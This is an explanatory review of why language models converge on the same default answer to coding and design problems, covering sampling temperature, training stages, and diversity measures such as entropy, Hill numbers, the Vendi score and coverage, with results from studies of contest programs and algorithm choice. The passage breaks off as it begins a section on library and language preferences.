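# Why language models give the same answer to design and coding problems, and whether training or instructions cause it

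## What is a default answer, and what could cause one?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Many prompts have more than one good answer. A programmer who asks for a sorting function would accept any of several algorithms, and a shop owner who asks for a web page would accept any of many layouts. Yet when one model is sent such a prompt fifty times, most of its replies often contain the same solution. A model's default answer to a prompt is the valid answer it gives most often.

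Researchers call the narrowing of outputs toward one or a few answers homogenisation. Within-model convergence means that repeated samples from one model agree. Between-model convergence means that different models agree, which is more surprising because different companies built them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reported both across more than 70 models. However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of the measured similarity would be found between any two replies to the same prompt.

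The practical worry is that a default answer narrows what many people see at once. Hou and Tang point out in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) that many people put the same question to the same few models. By 2024, Kirk and colleagues had reported that one stage of training reduces the variety of a model's output, and Padmakumar and He had reported that writing with a model can make different people's texts more alike. The best summary of the effect on people is now *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people who worked with generative AI and people who worked without it. Output made with AI was more alike across people. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the difference at d = 0.334, a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores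 follow a bell curve, the average piece made with AI has a higher similarity score than about 63% of the pieces made without it.

That effect is small, but it was larger for tasks that resemble coding and design. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that convergence was stronger when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than in looser exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. The studies measured finished work that people had selected and edited, so they cannot show how narrow the models' own answers are or why.

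### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

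So the model gives every possible reply to a prompt some probability, usually a minute one. Many replies contain the same solution, however: two programs with different variable names and comments can use one algorithm. Adding up the probabilities of all the replies that contain a given solution yields

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{rest of prompt}),$$

the probability of that answer given the task and everything else in the prompt. The task is the specification, what a valid answer has to do. The rest may include a role ("you are a senior engineer"), a project name or a stated priority. Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, use nearly the same notation for code and call these extra elements cues. Nobody can sum over every possible reply, so researchers estimate the probability by sending one prompt many times, sorting the replies into answers and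 counting.

Whoever sorts the answers has to judge which ones count as different. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) count two answers as different if a user would see a meaningful difference between them, which depends on the task. For example, two solutions to a maths problem differ if they use different strategies, and two riddles differ if their creative elements do.

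### Sampling and temperature

To produce a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds before each draw. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z, and in the standard formula, as in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026),

$$P_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

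At a temperature (T) of 1, the software samples from the model's learned probabilities unchanged. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, these become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

Replies to the same prompt can still vary somewhat at T = 0, although in principle they should be identical. Among 5,674 combinations of model, task and cue that Narula and colleagues ran at T = 0, typically five times each, 16.5% produced programs from more than one family of algorithms.

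Raising the temperature to get more varied answers evens out the probabilities at every draw, including those where only one token is right, and very unlikely tokens can derail a text. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes that this can happen even at T = 1, which is why many systems exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Users are also losing the ability to set the temperature. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a developer guide, reports that the newest Claude models, and OpenAI's from GPT-5.1 on, reject requests that set it, while Gemini silently ignores the setting.

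### One request, five correct programs

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number (each number in the sequence is the sum of the two before it). Narula and colleagues distinguish five families of correct programs.

| Program | How it works | Time grows as | Memory grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | Calls itself for the two previous numbers, repeating much of the work | 2ⁿ | n |
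| Memoised recursion | Does the same, but stores each result for reuse | n | n |
| Bottom-up tabulation | Fills a table from the start of the sequence | n | n |
| Constant-memory loop | Keeps only the last two numbers | n | constant |
| Matrix exponentiation | Raises a small matrix to the nth power by repeated squaring | log n | constant |

All five return the same numbers, and all pass an ordinary test on small inputs.

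If the constant-memory loop has a probability of 80%, about 16 of 20 requests will return it. A user who asks five times has a one-in-three chance of seeing only the loop (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If matrix exponentiation has a probability of 1%, it appears on average once in a hundred requests. If a thousand programmers each ask once, about 800 of them get the loop, and none can tell from a single reply that the model could have given a different algorithm.

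The 80% is close to life. Pooling every model, cue and temperature, 3,362 of the 4,313 Fibonacci programs that Narula and colleagues sorted into these families used the loop, or 78%. Pooled figures need care, though. When the prompt assigned no role, the loop's share across 15 model configurations at T = 0 was only 45.7%. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, each asked 20 times without a cue, gave the loop all 20 times. The pooled share was lower because other models often returned something else, most commonly memoised recursion. Repetition within a model can thus be total while agreement between models is partial. (The unanimous runs were at T = 0, so they identify each model's likeliest answer without revealing how much probability the alternatives held.)

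### Few valid answers, or a narrow choice among many

A high share for one answer doesn't always mean the model is narrow. If the request requires constant memory, naive recursion, memoised recursion and tabulation are all wrong, which leaves two programs. If it also requires that time grow no faster than log n, only matrix exponentiation is left, and a model that returns it every time is correct. Jain and colleagues make the same point with geography. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one answer, so variety would be an error, but a model that always gives the same answer to "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has a default, because many answers are correct.

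A memory limit shrinks the set of valid answers, but a prompt that casts the model as a junior developer who likes simple approaches does not, since all five programs still do what the task asks. In the runs by Narula and colleagues, that role raised the loop's share from 45.7% to 100%. Only this second effect, where the model's choices narrow while the set of valid answers stays the same, is convergence in the sense that needs explaining.

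Obedience and narrowing are harder to tell apart in real prompts. One of the cues in the same experiments mentions devices with very little memory and asks the model to minimise memory use. This could mean that only the program using the least memory is valid, or that memory use should only decide between otherwise equal programs. Researchers have to choose one of these readings before they can count agreement after such a cue as obedience or as narrowing. Design prompts are harder still. Jain and colleagues give the example of a room designed for comfort and minimal energy consumption, where a solution can be checked only in part, so people may not agree on which answers are valid. Hou and Tang avoided this problem by using logic puzzles. They removed clues until a puzzle had, say, exactly four solutions, and told the model that any of them would do.

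### How a model gets its probabilities

Training sets the probabilities in stages. The leading companies publish little about their training, so research on where defaults arise relies on open models. One widely used open model is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released its training data and intermediate versions with the paper *Olmo 3*.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text for Olmo 3. It adjusts the model, token by token, to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?". Pretraining overlaps somewhat with the next stage, because Olmo 3's developers deliberately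 mixed some instruction data into the last part of base training.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example instructions paired with answers. Tülu 3, another open recipe from the same institute, used about a million examples. Most were synthetic, generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Models from different makers might give the same answers partly because some were trained on other models' answers.

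Preference tuning then trains the model on comparisons between replies. The comparisons come from people, or from a reward model that imitates their ratings, and training makes the better-rated kind of reply more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and about preferences too subtle to write down. A penalty commonly limits how far tuning moves the model from its starting point, so the answers that were likely before tuning still influence what it produces afterwards.

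Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems and rewards the answers that pass an automatic check, such as code that passes its tests. The loop and matrix exponentiation earn the same reward, and the model gets no extra credit for producing both. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts in this stage, which developers have since scaled up enormously. Some 2026 models depart from the four-stage sequence: their developers train several specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then teach one final model to imitate them all. Findings about Olmo or Tülu may not fully apply to these models.

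### The candidate causes

One possible cause is a learned prior, the preference among valid answers that a model acquires in pretraining. If 80% of the Fibonacci functions in the training text used the loop, even a base model that matched the text's proportions perfectly would return the loop 80% of the time. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that sameness probably begins in pretraining and that later stages reveal or magnify it.

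Post-training could instead be the main cause, through sharpening, which makes already likely answers even more likely. For example, it might turn an 80–20 split between two answers into 94–6. Halving the temperature would have the same effect, but post-training changes the model itself, so the user cannot undo it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias among the proposed mechanisms. Raters tend to favour text that feels familiar, and preference tuning passes that tendency on to the model. This account is partly compatible with the previous one, because pretraining might determine which answer is most likely and post-training how large its lead is.

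The way a problem is presented, such as the order of its options, also affects the default answer. Hou and Tang found that models' answers to puzzles often match the first solution that a simple step-by-step search would reach, and that reversing the order of the options changes the default accordingly. A prior over finished answers would not predict this change, because the puzzle has the same solutions in either order.

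Instructions and context can also narrow a model's answers. This is called prompt-induced convergence when the narrowing appears with a particular cue in the prompt and goes away without it. The junior-developer role is a clear case. But a cue can also change the answers without narrowing them. When Narula and colleagues gave the models the role of a computer science professor, matrix exponentiation rose from 0% to 42.9% of the Fibonacci programs, and no program had a majority.

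These causes can act together, so "training or instructions?" is in one respect a badly formed question. The word "professor" makes a model more likely to choose matrix exponentiation only because training linked the two. No prompt shows the learned prior on its own, since even a plain task needs some wording and some order. We can, however, test which change removes the convergence: deleting the cue, reordering the problem, or running the same prompt on an earlier stage of the same model.

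## How are diversity and coverage measured?

To find out which change removes a convergence, researchers first have to measure how strong it is. Suppose a task has four valid answers and two models each write 32 valid replies. Model A gives the four answers 24, 5, 2 and 1 times. Model B gives two of them 16 times each and never gives the other two. Which model counts as more diverse depends on the measure.

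### Counting answers

The simplest measure is the modal share, the fraction of valid replies that give the default answer. It is 75% for A and 50% for B. It does not depend on how the other replies vary, so A's modal share would still be 75% if its other eight replies had all given the same alternative.

Entropy takes in every answer. If $q_w$ is the share of valid replies that give answer $w$,

$$H = -\sum_w q_w \log q_w .$$

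Entropy is zero when all replies agree and highest when all answers are equally common. A value such as 1.14 bits is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert entropy into an effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy. If the entropy H is calculated with natural logarithms, this number is exp(H), which is 2.20 for A and 2 for B.

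Another effective number starts from the chance that two independent replies agree, which is the sum of the squared shares. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call it the collision probability. Its reciprocal,

$$N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_w q_w^2},$$

is 1.69 for A and 2 for B. So A is more diverse by entropy and B is more diverse by collisions.

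Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they use a formula that contains all these measures, the Hill number of order α:

$$D_\alpha = \Big(\sum_w q_w^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Rare answers count for less as the order rises. Order 0 is the number of different answers, order 1 (taken as a limit) is exp(H), order 2 is $N_2$, and infinite order is 1 divided by the modal share. Model A scores 4, 2.20, 1.69 and 1.33 at these orders, while model B scores 2 at every order, because A gives more different answers but B spreads its replies more evenly over its answers. A paper that reports an effective number therefore needs to give the order. Hou and Tang use order 2 in the puzzle experiments described in the previous section, and Schaeffer and colleagues use order 1.

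Coverage is the share of a known set of valid answers that appears at least once. It is 100% for A and 50% for B, even though B has the higher $N_2$.

| Measure | Formula (B = number of valid answers) | Model A (24, 5, 2, 1) | Model B (16, 16, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | largest q | 75% | 50% |
| Entropy | −Σ q log₂ q | 1.14 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective number, order 1 | exp(−Σ q ln q) | 2.20 | 2.00 |
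| Effective number, order 2 | 1/Σq² | 1.69 | 2.00 |
| Breadth | 1/(B·Σq²) | 42% | 50% |
| Coverage | different answers seen / B | 100% | 50% |

Hou and Tang define breadth as the order-2 effective number divided by B, the number of valid answers. This makes scores roughly comparable across puzzles with two, four and six solutions, but the lowest possible score is 1/B, which varies by puzzle. A breadth of 50% therefore means total repetition on a two-answer puzzle and moderate variety on a four-answer one.

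Distributions with different shapes can also have almost the same effective number. A model that gave one answer 23 times and another 9 times would score 1.68 at order 2, almost the same as A, although it has two fewer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the top share. In their own data, the effective number depended heavily on the counting rule. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time and recorded what each reply compared time to. The effective number was 6.23 across all 750 replies, but 132 of these offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that committed to one, it was 1.86.

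Coverage has the opposite weakness, since an answer given once counts as much as one given sixteen times. If A's rarest answer has a probability of 1 in 32, a second run of 32 replies would miss it 36% of the time. Coverage also requires a complete list of valid answers, which is available for puzzles but not for most programming tasks. Jangra and Muresan (2026) work around this for programming contests in *DivAlgo*. For each problem, they pick two human solutions that use different algorithms, and a model scores 1 if its programs include a match for both, and 0 otherwise. Sets of ten other human solutions succeed on only about 55–80% of problems, because many problems have more than two good approaches. A model's coverage should therefore be compared with that range rather than with 100%.

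### Measuring similarity without fixed answers

Nobody has a list of all the valid layouts for a shop's website. For such tasks researchers usually turn each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places similar texts near each other. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings serves as their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. The most common summary is the average over all pairs of n replies:

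$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Replies to the same prompt are fairly similar even when their answers differ, because they share a topic, a language and a format. This narrows the range of cosine scores. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.70–0.72 between replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Replies to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11. Suppose two replies have a cosine of 0.9 if they share an answer and 0.7 if they don't. Model A then averages 0.82 and model B 0.80. A model that always gave one answer would average 0.90, and one that spread its replies evenly over all four would average 0.75. The difference between these extremes is only 0.15, and a slightly different writing style could move the average by as much.

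The average also becomes less sensitive as variety grows. With two equally common and wholly dissimilar answers, the mean dissimilarity is about 0.5. With four it is 0.75, with eight 0.875, and it can never pass 1. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), avoids this by extending the effective number to similarities. It starts from a table K of the similarity between every pair of replies, with 1 for each reply and itself. If the λs are the eigenvalues of K/n,

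$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

When similarity is 1 for replies with the same answer and 0 otherwise, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the answers, so A scores 2.20 and B scores 2, as before. Doubling the number of equally common, dissimilar answers doubles the score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to the other Hill numbers.

The Vendi score can't be more accurate than the similarity function it uses. Two replies with a cosine of 0.7 have eigenvalues of 0.85 and 0.15, which gives a score of 1.53, even if the two ideas have nothing in common. The score is also hard to interpret as a count of designs. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0 for 73 websites. Sorting the same sites into six archetypes, with each leftover site as its own type, gives an effective number of 6.0 at order 2 and 8.0 at order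 1. Cropping the pages raises the Vendi score to as much as 16.3. These scores can be used to compare two sets of sites processed the same way, but a score of 12.0 doesn't establish that there were twelve designs.

Another approach is to let an algorithm group nearby embeddings and then count the clusters. The count varies with the clustering method. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three methods to replies on twelve topics. One found 22–41 clusters per topic, another 6–17 and the third 4–23. The count also doesn't measure how evenly the replies are spread across clusters. Ten replies count as two clusters whether they split nine to one or five to five.

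Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They distinguish variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Model A has more variety than model B but worse balance. The researchers built collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one of these respects, some from simulated points and some from Wikipedia sentences, and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. Average pairwise distance did well on the simulated points, but its correlation with the true order fell by about half on real text. On real text, the order-1 Vendi score averaged 0.77 and a measure called graph entropy averaged 0.88. No measure responded to only one component, and results changed with the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise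 distance at all. The exact ranking of the measures may not hold for 50 replies to one prompt, because the test collections were far larger and broader, but the squeezed scale of average pairwise distance is reason enough to be wary of it.

### Form and content

Two replies can express the same idea without sharing a word. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. The replies "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful" all give the same answer in different words.

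To test whether measures can distinguish varied content from varied wording, the researchers had people write five replies with different content, then pick one and rephrase it five times. Measures based on wording, such as the proportion of word sequences that are unique, separated the two sets poorly, with correlations of 0.33–0.57 across three tasks. The best embedding measure reached 0.59–0.77, and human raters reached 0.63–0.85. When the researchers varied a model's temperature, the wording measures tracked the change best, so they concluded that temperature mostly changes form. They used small models from around 2019, so that conclusion may not hold for current models, but it is a good reason not to treat a higher wording score as evidence of new ideas. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) also reports low agreement between form-based and content-based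 measures.

Embeddings pick up form too. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census* (2026), Parikh scored models by how widely their free-form answers were scattered. The model ernie-4.5 looked like the clearest outlier, but on inspection the distance came from its wordiness and formatting. Limited to one word, it gave rather conventional answers. The census therefore asks for one word ("Name a tree") and compares the words exactly. It scores an answer by its surprisal,

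$$s = -\log_2 \frac{n+1}{N+V},$$

where n is the number of times other models gave that answer, N is the number of answers they gave in total and V is the number of different answers. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among other models. The census reports variety within a model separately, because a model that names gouda every time it is asked for a cheese is unusual and also perfectly repetitive.

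Exact matching relies on limiting answers to one word, but most design and coding answers don't fit in a word, and the limit can itself change the answer. When asked for a painter in one word, models most often name Picasso, but without the limit they most often name van Gogh. For trees, oak makes up about 95% of answers with or without the limit.

A language model can also judge whether two replies differ in a way that matters for the task. Jain and colleagues compared several measures with the majority view of 11 people. On design and practical problem-solving prompts, the correlation was 0.46 for vocabulary, 0.66 for embeddings and 0.83–1.00 for three judge models told to look for different solution strategies. This category had only 15 pairs of replies, so the gap between methods is more reliable than the exact values.

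### Why correctness tests cannot detect a default

The usual score for code generation is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes the tests. If c of n sampled programs pass, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This formula counts how many programs passed and ignores everything else about them. If all 32 programs from models A and B are correct, both models score 100%, and so would a model that wrote the same correct program 32 times. Narula and colleagues point out that widely used benchmarks such as HumanEval, by design, do not measure which algorithm a model chooses.

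Harder tests help a little. Narula and colleagues added tests that required programs to handle a tree 2,000 levels deep and to compute the 36th Fibonacci number within one second, and 26.5% of the naive recursive programs in their experiments failed these tests. Such tests can rule out algorithms that are too slow or use too much memory, but they can't distinguish between the algorithms that pass.

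### Sorting programs into algorithms

Finding a default in code requires identifying the algorithm in each program. Narula and colleagues used rules that search a program's syntax tree, which represents its nested structure without comments and formatting. In a check on 100 programs, the rules agreed with the reference labels 87% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 82% for parsing expressions to about 95% for traversing trees, and was about 90% for the Fibonacci task. The rules left 5.2% of all outputs unclassified, and the reported shares exclude these.

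In a second check, GPT-4o judged 110 programs. It gave the same label for 80 and an equally correct but more or less specific one for 17. Eight cases were ambiguous, and five were real disagreements. Narula and colleagues estimate that misclassification adds an error of about five percentage points to a share based on 40 programs, which is small compared with the effects they report, such as that of the junior-developer role. But they treat the mistakes as random, and most of them confuse families with similar structure. More samples won't remove a consistent confusion between, for example, memoised recursion and tabulation.

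Researchers have to write syntax-tree rules for each task, which limited that study to 11 tasks. Language-model judges scale better. *PRISM* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compile a list of 39 algorithms from 1,000 generated answers, then used a smaller model to match each answer to the list. A fixed list may miss rare approaches, which are important to detect when measuring diversity.

Jangra and Muresan compared methods on 100 pairs of contest programs using AUC, the chance that a method rates a random pair with the same algorithm as more similar than a random pair with different algorithms. Guessing would score 0.5. Six commercial models acting as judges scored about 0.85 against the majority of the other judges. A code embedding scored 0.71, and a comparison of dependency graphs (which map how parts of a program rely on each other) scored 0.66. On a set of 700 pairs, an embedding that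 they had trained on judges' labels scored 0.73. They use this embedding to compute their Vendi scores, so those scores are quite noisy.

These figures measure agreement with language models, so they would not reveal a bias that all the judges share. Human labels would not easily fix this, because people also disagree about whether two programs use the same algorithm. Jangra and Muresan cite an annotation study by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which agreement between people fell from a κ of 0.58 to 0.25 as the programs' text became more different (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Pairs of contest programs typically differ far more than the minimum required for that study's harder group.

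Some teams train a classifier to decide whether two replies are equivalent. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) report 79% accuracy on 100 pairs of open-ended replies in *NoveltyBench*. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 89% on 200 pairs of solutions to problems with checkable answers. Errors on pairs add up when the classifier is used to count how many different answers a set of replies contains. If it wrongly separates equivalent replies one time in five, and its errors are independent, ten replies with the same answer will be counted as two or more answers 87% of the time.

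Comparing programs by running them can be more accurate than comparing their embeddings. Zhang and Lu (2026), whose results Jangra and Muresan reproduce, execute two programs and compare their intermediate states. On a small hand-made set, their method gave an average similarity of 1.00 to pairs that behave alike and 0.46 to pairs that behave differently, while the trained embedding gave 0.87 and 0.65. The method only works when two programs pass through comparable intermediate steps, as sorting algorithms do but many contest solutions don't.

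### Comparing with chance

Even a model with no preference has a most frequent answer in any finite sample. If it chooses between two equally likely answers 32 times, the more frequent one makes up about 57% of the sample on average, not 50%. The figure is 35% for four answers and 26% for six. Model A's modal share is therefore 40 points above chance, and Model B's is 15 points above. The chance level is higher in smaller samples, reaching 69% for five draws from two answers.

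Two models can also agree by chance. A third of Hou and Tang's symbolic puzzles had two solutions, a third had four and a third had six, so two models would share a default about 30% of the time if one of them chose at random.

### Comparing with people

The usual baseline, a pool of human answers, is natural but demanding. A pool of 25 human solutions to a contest problem may come from 25 programmers with different habits, while all the model's solutions come from one model. Each programmer might have a default as strong as the model's, and the pool would still be diverse. The pool is the right comparison for what happens when many programmers switch to one model, but testing whether a model is narrower than a person would require asking the same person many times. Jangra and Muresan's finding that models' programs are much less varied than human pools therefore does not show whether a model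 is narrower than one person.

A human baseline also depends on who answers the prompts. In NoveltyBench, eight of the researchers each answered them. All eight worked or studied at one institution, so Zhang and colleagues treat the variety in their answers as a lower bound on human variety. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot of replies from people recruited online, but didn't use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

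### Sample size and validity

Larger samples turn up more rare answers. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of appearing in 32 replies and a 95% chance of appearing in 300. Coverage and counts of distinct answers therefore rise with sample size, and the Vendi score tends to as well. To compare models with people fairly, Jangra and Muresan took 25 correct solutions from each on the 412 problems where both had at least 25. The ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing a sample with replacement, which adds duplicates and makes the set look less diverse than it is, so *One Tool, One Taste?* avoids it.

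Diversity also says little without validity, since a model that writes random text would be extremely diverse. Among the 20 models in NoveltyBench, Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers, 6.74 in ten replies, against 2.88 for GPT-4o. But Zhang and colleagues also computed a score that combines novelty with quality:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{\text{new } i} u_i\, p^{i-1}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}} .$$

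Here k is the number of replies, $u_i$ is the quality of reply i from 1 to 10, and p is the probability that the user asks for another reply, which is set at 0.8. The sum in the numerator includes only replies that give a new answer, so a repeated answer adds nothing to the score. GPT-4o had the higher score, 3.27 to 2.81.

A single score that combines variety and validity hides which one changed, so it is often better to report them separately. Hou and Tang compute breadth from valid replies only and report the percentage of valid replies beside it. Even then, invalid replies can distort the comparison by shrinking the sample. When Jangra and Muresan asked Gemma-4-E4B for several programs at once, the number of correct programs per ten fell from 8.0 to 3.3. Its coverage of two different human algorithms also fell, from 34% to 31%. They attribute this drop to the smaller number of correct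 programs, not to a lack of variety.

### How much variety is right

The right amount of diversity depends on the task, so the highest score on these measures is not always the best. An even spread is correct for rolling a die, but for Fibonacci functions, an even spread over the five families would mean that one program in five takes exponential time. Often the sensible target is a particular distribution, such as the answers of the population that a model is meant to represent.

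Skobelev and colleagues measure the distance from such a target by the collision ratio,

$$R = \frac{\sum_w q_w^2 \ \text{(model)}}{\sum_w p_w^2 \ \text{(target)}},$$

where the $p_w$ are the target's shares. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than the target does, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which they find does happen. For programs, which are rarely identical, they replace exact matches with the average similarity of syntax trees. If human programmers split 24, 5, 2 and 1 over the four answers in the example, model A has exactly the right amount of variety, and B, with an R of 0.84, has too much.

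The ratio compares only how concentrated the two distributions are, so a model could score a perfect 1 while giving the programmers' rarest answer 24 times out of 32. Detecting this mismatch requires comparing each answer's share in the two distributions.

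## How narrow are models' answers to familiar coding and design problems?

Programming contests allow an unusually direct comparison between models and people, because many people have solved each problem and automatic tests can check every program. Jangra and Muresan gave 24 models 1,000 contest problems and requested 50 C++ programs per problem from each model, using separate requests with the same plain prompt at a temperature of 0.8. They kept the programs that passed the tests and compared them with about 27 correct human programs per problem.

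### Algorithms in programming contests

The most varied model, Gemini-3.8-flash, had an average Vendi score of 4.84, compared with 14.27 for the human pools. The Vendi score is an effective number of different programs, computed from their similarity. These averages put the model at 34% of human diversity, but they come from samples of different sizes. Gemini-3.8-flash wrote about 43 correct programs per problem, more than the human pools contained, and Vendi scores tend to rise as a sample grows. When Jangra and Muresan drew equal numbers of programs from the model and the human pools, about 25 each, the scores were 4.18 and 13.29, which gives the paper's headline figure of about 31%.

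This ratio can't be used to rank the models. At equal sample sizes, the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B reaches 85% of the human score (3.04 against 3.59), but that figure covers only the 49 problems it solved more than once and compares about eight programs from each side. Eight programs can't contain many algorithms, which limits both scores. Those 49 problems were also easier and had less varied solutions, with the full human pools averaging only 9.54.

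The difference in algorithms between people and models may be smaller than the Vendi scores suggest. The embedding used to compute the scores is noisy, and part of the human variety is probably coding style, which differs more between 27 authors than between repeated outputs of one model. The human score of 14.27 doesn't mean that people used fourteen algorithms, which would require about one new algorithm for every two contestants.

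Models also look much narrower than a pool of programmers on the benchmark's coverage score, which checks for matches to two chosen human solutions. The score relies on a language model's labels for each program's paradigm (its general strategy), techniques and data structures, rather than on embeddings. On problems where the two solutions used different paradigms, ten programs from the open model Gemma-4-31b matched both 28% of the time, compared with 70% for ten other human programs. Where the two solutions differed only in their data structures, the figures were 10% and 80%.

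For each problem, the researchers also counted how many programs resembled each of the two human solutions. The more common an approach was among people, the more of a model's programs used it, with an average correlation of 0.695. A model that matched the human proportions exactly would also show a high correlation, but its programs would be as varied as people's. These models appear to favour the popular approach more heavily than people do. They may be imitating human code, or the popular approach may be the one that anyone would most readily think of after reading the problem.

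Pooling the programs of all 24 models raised the Vendi score to 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the most varied single model at the same sample size. The pooled score is still less than half the human score. Lee and colleagues had found something similar in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (2025). They used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether two programs shared an algorithm, grouped the programs by algorithm, and found more groups when they mixed models or raised the temperature. Research on the question dates to at least 2024, when *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* compared models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on samples of 50 problems.

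### Can a different prompt bring out the missing algorithms?

A model might repeat one algorithm because it can't produce others, or because it is unlikely to. To distinguish these possibilities, Jangra and Muresan tried several ways of getting more variety from three open models. They changed the temperature. They also used verbalized sampling, in which they asked for five solutions in a single reply, and iterative generation, in which they showed the model its earlier solutions and asked for a fundamentally different approach, for up to five rounds. They generated 50 programs per problem with each method.

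These are the results for Gemma-4-31b, the strongest of the three, with equal numbers of model and human programs:

| Method | Programs that pass | Model's Vendi score | Human score, same problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 76.9% | 3.42 | 13.18 | 26% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 76.8% | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 76.4% | 4.58 | 13.16 | 35% |
| Verbalized sampling | 73.0% | 7.45 | 13.01 | 57% |
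| Iterative generation | 74.2% | 8.83 | 13.31 | 66% |

Iterative generation added about ten times as much diversity as raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2, and lost few correct answers. The paper's figure of 70.5% covers only the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs on each side. Gemma-4-31b solves those problems fairly reliably, so 66% is a better estimate for the whole benchmark.

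Weaker models gained much less. Phi-4's score rose from 3.22 to 4.16 with iterative generation, but the share of its programs that passed fell from 31% to 24%. A model that can barely find one correct solution is unlikely to find five different ones. Combining the varied programs of all three models raised the score only from 8.83 to 9.53, at three times the cost.

With iterative generation, Gemma-4-31b covered both human paradigms on 61% of problems, close to the 70% for other human programs. So it could produce many of the strategies missing from its ordinary answers. But when the two solutions differed only in data structure, it covered both on 23% of problems, compared with 80% for people. The instruction to use a fundamentally different approach may have steered the model away from such small variations.

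The researchers also tested recoverability, or whether a model can produce a rarely given answer when the prompt points to it. They first used half of a model's ordinary programs to identify which of the two human approaches was its default. When the prompt named the default, the programs' overlap with that approach's paradigm rose only from 91.5% to 93.8%. When the prompt named the other approach, overlap with that approach's paradigm rose from 15.4% to 34.7%.

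Naming the alternative more than doubled its use, but most programs still didn't match it. Jangra and Muresan conclude that the strategies are latent in the models to some extent. The failures are harder to interpret because the prompt gave only labels, such as "greedy" and "prefix sum", without explaining how the approach would work on that problem. Even a model that knows a technique well may have difficulty turning its label into a correct program. On problems with two different paradigms, Gemma-4-31b's coverage was 47% when the prompt named both, compared with 61% when it only asked for something different.

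### Libraries and programming languages

Ordinary programming involves choices that contests leave out, such as which language to write in and which libraries (packages of ready-made code) to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They selected 525 Python tasks whose descriptions did not name the libraries in the reference solution, and collected three replies per task from each model.

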